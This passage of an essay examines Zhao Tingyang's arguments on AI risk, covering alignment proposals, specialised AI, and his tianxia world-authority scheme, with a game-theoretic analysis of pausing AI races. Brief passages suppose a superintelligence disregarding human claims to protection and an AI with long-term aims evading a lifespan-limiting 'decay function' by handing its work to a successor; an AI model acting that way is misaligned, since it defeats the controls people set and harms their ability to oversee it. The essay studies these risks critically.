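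Two of the proposals Xia reviews depend on this distinction. Bostrom suggested that an AI might study human behaviour, culture and psychology to infer norms that fit humanity's collective wishes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it does not know at first and has to learn from what people do. Russell has compared such a machine to a criminologist, who can study criminals without becoming one.

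Zhao could answer that preferences can be cruel too. A machine that perfectly served a greedy man would not be greedy itself, but it might harm his neighbours just as much as if it were. The usual remedy is to have the AI serve the wishes people would have if they were better informed and more considerate, but somebody must then decide what counts as considerate. Wang, in *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, objects that a few private companies are now writing these ideals on behalf of all humanity, and wants open and continuing deliberation instead. This is a fair objection to letting those companies choose the ideals, but it does not show that AI would be safer without any.

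Zhao told the forum that a code of AI ethics would not help either. He asked how ethics could bind AI when it cannot reliably bind people, who often forget what is right when they see a profit. But by his own account, people break the rules because they are selfish, and AI has no selfish genes. If AI really did start out good, ethics might work better on machines than on people. Zhao could reply that even a good-natured AI could reject any rule if it were a free subject. In that case the danger comes from the AI's freedom, and leaving the AI unaligned would not remove that danger.

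Zhao said the key question is whether humans keep the ability to control AI. He thought they still had it in 2025, because they understood both themselves and AI, but he expected them to lose it once some of AI's abilities far exceeded theirs. Judging by his 2026 account of how fast AI learns, that advantage is already shrinking.

### Living with machines that have their own values

Zeng Yi, who studies AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke after Zhao and agreed that aligning AI to humans was wrong. He proposed "joint alignment", in which humans and superintelligence shape a shared society and human values also change. He also gave a strong reason to doubt that it would work. If people demanded protection because they had created the superintelligence, it might reply that they seemed like ants to it, and that people had never protected ants.

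Xia calls a similar proposal "value symbiosis". It requires humans and machines to benefit from each other's existence and to recognise each other as valuable in their own right. Xia does not think programmers can write human values into a machine or teach it those values by rewarding good answers, because much of what people know about living together comes from having bodies and needs. So the machine would need a vulnerable body, from which it would develop its own values.

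Xia admits that those values might be hostile. Zhao traces hostility to desires and values, so for him a machine with a body that can die would be close to the worst possible design, because mortality gives it a reason to want things. Xia also calls for machines that can sympathize with others, but sympathy has not kept people from killing one another. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony, but showing that this is possible is much easier than showing how to achieve it.

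Sun and Wang worry about the opposite influence, in which people gradually adopt the values of machines. They call this "reverse value alignment". It starts when people trust a system that only appears to share their values. They then let it guide their judgements and learn to phrase their thoughts in ways it handles well. Eventually, whatever the machine cannot calculate comes to seem unimportant. This could happen without any AI intending it.

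Their remedy is to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance, which is almost exactly the future Zhao dreads. But they also want to limit each AI's lifespan, abilities, resources and influence. For example, they suggest a "decay function" that gradually weakens a model until it stops working. This has an advantage over Zhao's bomb because a date is much easier to define than a forbidden change of mind. However, it would still give an AI with long-term aims a reason to hand its work to a successor before it stops working.

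### Only specialised AI

In his 2026 interview on 中国军网, Zhao advises building only specialised AI, without creativity or reflexivity. This would avoid most of these problems because there would be no self-aware AI to control. He offers the advice as a guess about the best way for humans and AI to work together, and says that people will become "waste" unless they continue to lead and decide.

Others have defended similar ideas on engineering grounds. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many separate services, each with a limited task, could together do what people want from a superintelligence without any one system pursuing its own goals in the wider world. A translation program, for example, can do its job without controlling the electricity grid.

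Specialised systems can still be dangerous in the wrong hands. At the Tsinghua forum, Yao praised AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but warned that AI's advances in biology might help someone create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. These organisms could be lethal because immune systems might fail to recognise them. An AI specialised in programming, which Zhao counts among the safest kinds, could also help someone build a general AI.

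His advice also depends on what he means by general AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Such agents can move between searching, writing, programming and shopping, and choose the order. This looks much like "the ability to manage abilities", Zhao's own description of general AI. If these agents count as general AI, his advice comes too late, and people would have to give up tools they already use. If they don't count because they have no model of consciousness, his advice permits them, and AI can take over many of the decisions he wants to reserve for people.

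The ban on reflexivity is even harder to apply. Nobody knows how human consciousness became reflexive, so researchers cannot tell which experiments would make a machine reflexive, and they might do so while trying to make it better at mathematics.

Zhao also remarks that nobody can stop a technology that saves effort or gives pleasure. He attributes the drive to develop technology to greed and the desire to conquer the infinite, and he says people cannot advance much further in biology or cosmology, or travel into space, without AI. Specialised systems could meet some of these demands, but someone who uses ten of them has to divide up the work, carry results from one to the next and notice when the results conflict. A general agent removes that labour, so by Zhao's reasoning people will want it. Following his advice would therefore require an authority strong enough to stop everyone who wanted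 to build or buy such agents, and he thinks only a new kind of world politics could provide one.

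## Tianxia as a political answer to AI risk

The new world politics Zhao proposes is *tianxia*, a theory he developed years before he wrote about AI. He starts from the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang about 3,000 years ago. According to *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (Zhao 2009), the Zhou were a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people who suddenly had to lead about a thousand other tribes, while the defeated Shang alone numbered more than a million. The Zhou could not control so many people by force, so they designed a system that the other tribes would gain from joining.

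Zhao's political thought begins with the world. Greek political thought began with the city, and he thinks modern Western thought still begins with units that are too small, the individual and the nation-state. He calls today's Earth a "non-world" because no institution governs it on behalf of everyone who lives there.

### What tianxia requires

In November 2019 Zhao defended the theory before a group of philosophers at the Free University of Berlin. In *Berlin debates*, the record of the meeting that he published with Feger and colleagues, he gives three principles for a world constitution.

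Zhao calls one of them the internalisation of the world. Every person and every country belongs to the system, so nobody can gain by pushing burdens onto outsiders. Another is relational rationality, which puts reducing hostility between people ahead of maximising anyone's individual gain. It rests on Zhao's view that things are what they are only through their relations, so that to exist is already to exist with others.

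The remaining principle, Confucian Improvement, requires any change that benefits one party to benefit every other party too. Economists usually use a weaker standard, the Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. Suppose two countries each have an income of 10. A change to 15 and 10 is a Pareto improvement, but it fails Zhao's test because the second country gains nothing. A change to 15 and 11 passes, and so does a change to 30 and 10.1. Stefan Gosepath, one of the Berlin philosophers, objected that a dominant party could satisfy the rule and still dominate. Zhao conceded that the rule does not make everyone equally well off. He thinks it is still better than the alternatives, and that too much enthusiasm for equality could ruin a civilisation.

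### Empire, federation and the United Nations

Zhao distinguishes tianxia from the Chinese empire that followed it. In his account, the tianxia system ended in 221 BC, when the first emperor of Qin annexed the other states and began to rule them from the centre. He therefore rejects the common view that the tribute system of the Ming and Qing dynasties, many centuries later, shows what tianxia was like.

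He also denies that he wants a world state. Existing countries would keep control of their domestic affairs, and a new layer above them would deal with global problems, including nuclear weapons, climate change, genetic science and AI. The historian Peter Zarrow (2025), reviewing the English edition of Zhao's *All under Heaven*, describes this as "world sovereignty" limiting national sovereignty. It sounds much like a federation, and Zhao distinguishes the two with an argument from the ancient philosopher Mozi, who thought that order has to come down from the largest political unit, because a collection of families does not make a peaceful society and a collection of states does not make a peaceful world. Zhao's proposal therefore differs from a federation in where authority comes from, but much less in what that authority would do from day to day.

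Tianxia contrasts more sharply with the United Nations, which Zhao calls an *agora* without a *polis*, a place for public discussion without a political community. Governments use it to bargain over their own interests, and it has no power above theirs with which to resist a superpower.

### From AI risk to a world authority

Zhao brought tianxia into his writing on AI in the 2018 essay, as the political complement to his technical safeguards. He goes further in the 2022 book, where, according to Zhou, he argues that the world needs a new politics to control capital and power, and that only a tianxia system can manage the risks of technology. A global authority could limit any high-risk activity.

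The case for tianxia is that AI risk is global while political control is national. A dangerous AI built in one country could harm people in all of them, so a country that bans risky research is still exposed to what others build. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that no global problem can be controlled locally, and that technology keeps advancing while political institutions lag behind. Requiring a self-destruct mechanism or allowing only specialised AI would need an enforcer with power over every laboratory.

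He says less about why governments that understood the danger would not hold back. A small game, which is not Zhao's own, illustrates why. Two states each decide whether to pause the development of dangerous AI or to race. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to state A, and the second is its value to state B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
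| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

Now suppose an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on any state that races.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
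| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now gets 3 from pausing and 2 from racing if B pauses, and 1 from pausing and 0 from racing if B races. Both states pause, though neither has become kinder or wiser. Any penalty above 1 would have had the same effect.

A reward of 2 for pausing would also work, and it is closer to Zhao's theory. One of his conditions for a tianxia system is that the benefits of joining outweigh those of staying outside, as quoted in the *Asian Review of Books*' review of *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*. For AI, that might mean sharing medical discoveries or computing power with every country that accepted the limits.

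Confucian Improvement requires that a change benefit everyone, which can give the leading state a veto over a pause. In this game, the rule favours moving from a race to a pause because both states gain. But suppose A is so far ahead that when both race, A gets 4 and B gets 1. A pause worth 3 to each would raise the total from 5 to 6, but the rule would forbid it because A would be worse off. B would have to give A more than 1 to make the pause acceptable. Zhao could reply that nobody wins a race to build a being that replaces humanity, but that would only make a pause acceptable to the leading state if it believed him.

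### Whether a treaty would be enough

A rival could impose the penalty in this game without a world authority. If A breaks an agreement to pause, and B finds out and starts racing again, A's payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is a penalty of 2. Two rivals could therefore keep an agreement going with good inspectors and a credible threat to resume racing.

The inspectors do not have to be perfect. With a fixed penalty of 2 and a 60% chance of detection, a state that cheats by racing expects to lose 1.2, more than the 1 it gains. At 40% it expects to lose only 0.8, so it still comes out ahead. A larger penalty can make up for weaker inspection.

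States have limited dangerous technologies by treaty before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases. The Montreal Protocol, signed the same year, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Eventually every country joined. This example may not disprove Zhao's claim in Berlin that international politics has never resolved a deep conflict, since protecting the ozone layer was hardly a deep conflict. It is stronger evidence against his claim that problems of world scale need something above the state.

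A working tianxia would avoid three weaknesses of a treaty. First, states can leave a treaty, as the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Second, retaliation comes late. The delay matters little with missiles, which take years to build in large numbers, but an AI that could rapidly improve its successors might give the cheat a lead that no rival could close. Third, a treaty that relies on retaliation gives two states that are already racing no reason to stop unless both stop together. Under tianxia, a penalty imposed from outside would give each state a reason to stop even if the other did not.

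Both solutions assume that the states see the same game. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, doubts this. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong argues that countries and companies define the risk in ways that suit their own strengths, so shared warnings do not end the competition. Dong would rather have "competitive governance laboratories" to test different systems of rules in practice. This is sensible for discrimination or unemployment, where a country can learn from a mistake, but it is a poor way to find out whether a self-aware AI can be contained.

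Zhao's theory is meant to go beyond penalties by changing how states understand their interests. The legal scholar Luise Müller asked him in Berlin what would make everyone comply with relational rationality, and whether a central power would have to punish those who did not. He answered that altruism is too rare and fragile to rely on, that he trusts neither political authority nor democracy as it now works, and that he had no practical strategy to offer. His answer leaves the penalty unexplained, even though the game's outcome depends entirely on it.

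### Hegemony and history

William Callahan, a scholar of international politics, argued in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that tianxia would install a new hegemony, modelled on the hierarchy of imperial China, rather than end hegemony. Zhao has at times used language that invites this criticism. In his earlier essay *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven'*, he suggested that tianxia could be considered the ideal of "a perfect empire".

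Zhao replied to such worries in Berlin. He said that he had rebuilt the theory partly to remove the hierarchy and central dominance of the old one, that tianxia would have to belong to everyone, and that the person who proposed it could just as well have come from Liechtenstein or Brazil. Zarrow agrees that Zhao does not use the theory to disguise Chinese expansion, but thinks he fails to see China's own record of imperialism. China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) is harsher. It argues that tianxia appeals to the Chinese state in large part because it can discredit the American-led order, and places Zhao at the head of a group of thinkers who caricature the West.

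Zhao's motives matter less than who would control the force. An authority over AI would have to be able to stop the United States and China, where the leading laboratories are. If one of them ran it, Callahan would be right. If neither did, the authority would need more power than either country, and it is hard to see why they would create it.

In a 2015 essay, the historian Ge Zhaoguang challenged the theory's historical basis, arguing that the historical tianxia always divided insiders from outsiders, Chinese from barbarians and superiors from inferiors, and that rulers maintained these divisions by force. Zarrow adds that Koreans and Vietnamese worked hard to keep their borders, and doubts that the Dzungars, a Central Asian people whom the Qing conquered, ever saw themselves as part of the tianxia family. Defenders point out that the boundary was cultural and anyone could cross it. Shuchen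 Xiang favours a reading in which becoming Chinese simply meant becoming civilised, though a Korean scholar might have objected to equating the two.

Zhao responds to historical criticism by saying that the facts about the Zhou do not matter very much. He says that the concept was theirs but the theory is his own invention, and that philosophers develop great ideas while historians check them. This protects the theory but leaves it without its only evidence, because if the Zhou did not keep the peace through a system without outsiders, nobody has shown that such a system can work.

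Zhao also admits that the system failed. In his 2009 account, the central government had six divisions of troops and a large member state had three, so the centre could defeat any one member but could not oppress them all. The centre eventually proved too weak to restrain its most ambitious members, and Zhao remarks that the system declined because it was "too good to exist". An authority over AI would face the same problem with much less room for error, since one ambitious member might be enough to make it fail.

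### Who would check the authority

Making the centre stronger brings the opposite danger. The Zhou system had at least two checks on its rulers: member states had armies and could revolt, and people could move from one state to another. An authority strong enough to shut down any laboratory on Earth would have little to fear from a revolt, and nobody could leave a system with no outside.

Zhao has sketched one institution that might restrain it, which he calls "smart democracy". The people would first vote for what they want. Two committees, one of scientists and one of scholars in the humanities, would then approve or veto the result. He says the members would be respected people, free from government and party control. If the public voted to build general AI for the comforts it could bring, the scientists might veto the proposal because of the risk.

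But the committees can only refuse what the public has chosen. They could not stop an authority that ignored them, and Zhao does not explain who would appoint them or remove a corrupt member. Zarrow complains more broadly that Zhao says little about what a tianxia system would look like and almost nothing about how to get there. Zhao also leaves out companies. When the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser asked how tianxia would control them, Zhao admitted that he had not studied them much. This is a large gap because Zhao wants a world authority to restrain capital, and companies build most of the advanced AI.

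Bostrom addresses the problem of enforcement more directly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few household materials. He argues that to survive such a discovery, humanity might need global governance that could settle the most serious conflicts between states, and policing thorough enough to stop almost any individual from using it to cause mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones while computers search the recordings for signs of danger.

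Bostrom's argument applies only if the urn contains a black ball, which he does not claim, and he warns that such powers could support a tyranny. Zhao believes the world needs its own political institution whatever the urn contains, and AI has made the need more urgent. Yet if he is right about self-aware AI, he also needs something like Bostrom's policing. Inspectors can find a huge data centre by the electricity it uses, but if a small group could one day build a reflexive machine with ordinary computers, governing the relations between states would not be enough. A world authority that watched every programmer, however, would come close to what Zhao fears. He told the Berlin meeting that he could already hear the footsteps of a new despotism that rules through technology.

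### The politics of 2026

Unlike Zhao, China's government wants a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, set out this official position at a forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the business news outlet Yicai reported in July 2026. He argued that only the UN can bring together 193 member states, that it already has specialised agencies for matters such as telecommunications and labour, and that it has set up an independent scientific body on AI. These are good reasons to hold the discussion at the UN, but they don't answer Zhao's main objection, which is that the UN has no power over a member that refuses to listen.

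Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference shared some themes with Zhao's work, including human control of AI and shared prosperity. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Powell, in *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, hopes that the speech will lead to a "Digital Westphalia". The name refers to the 1648 treaties of Westphalia, which Zhao blames for the belief that no political interest stands above the nation-state. Chinese policy keeps the primacy of the nation-state, which is the part of the present order Zhao most wants to change, so the similar language is not evidence that he has shaped that policy.

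A national law on AI would also leave the state in charge. The United States could, for example, require outside testing of powerful models, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait a few months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would come closer than any UN discussion to the power Zhao would give a world authority, and it would deal with the companies he neglects. Given his worry about capital, he might still suspect that the industry would end up controlling its regulator.

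Such a law would have little power over laboratories in a rival country. If only American companies slowed down, the United States might end up in the cell of the table where it gets 1 and the other side gets 4. A leader may be able to risk a delay of a few months, but not a permanent ban on general AI, which is what Zhao's advice amounts to.

Zhao would also object to relying on a national government to control AI training. He warned in 2009 that the world falls into disorder when one player also writes the rules, and a government that can block training within its borders has its own reasons to want the most powerful AI. But voters and courts can at least restrain such a government, and foreign rivals can resist it. Zhao has not said who could restrain or resist a world authority.
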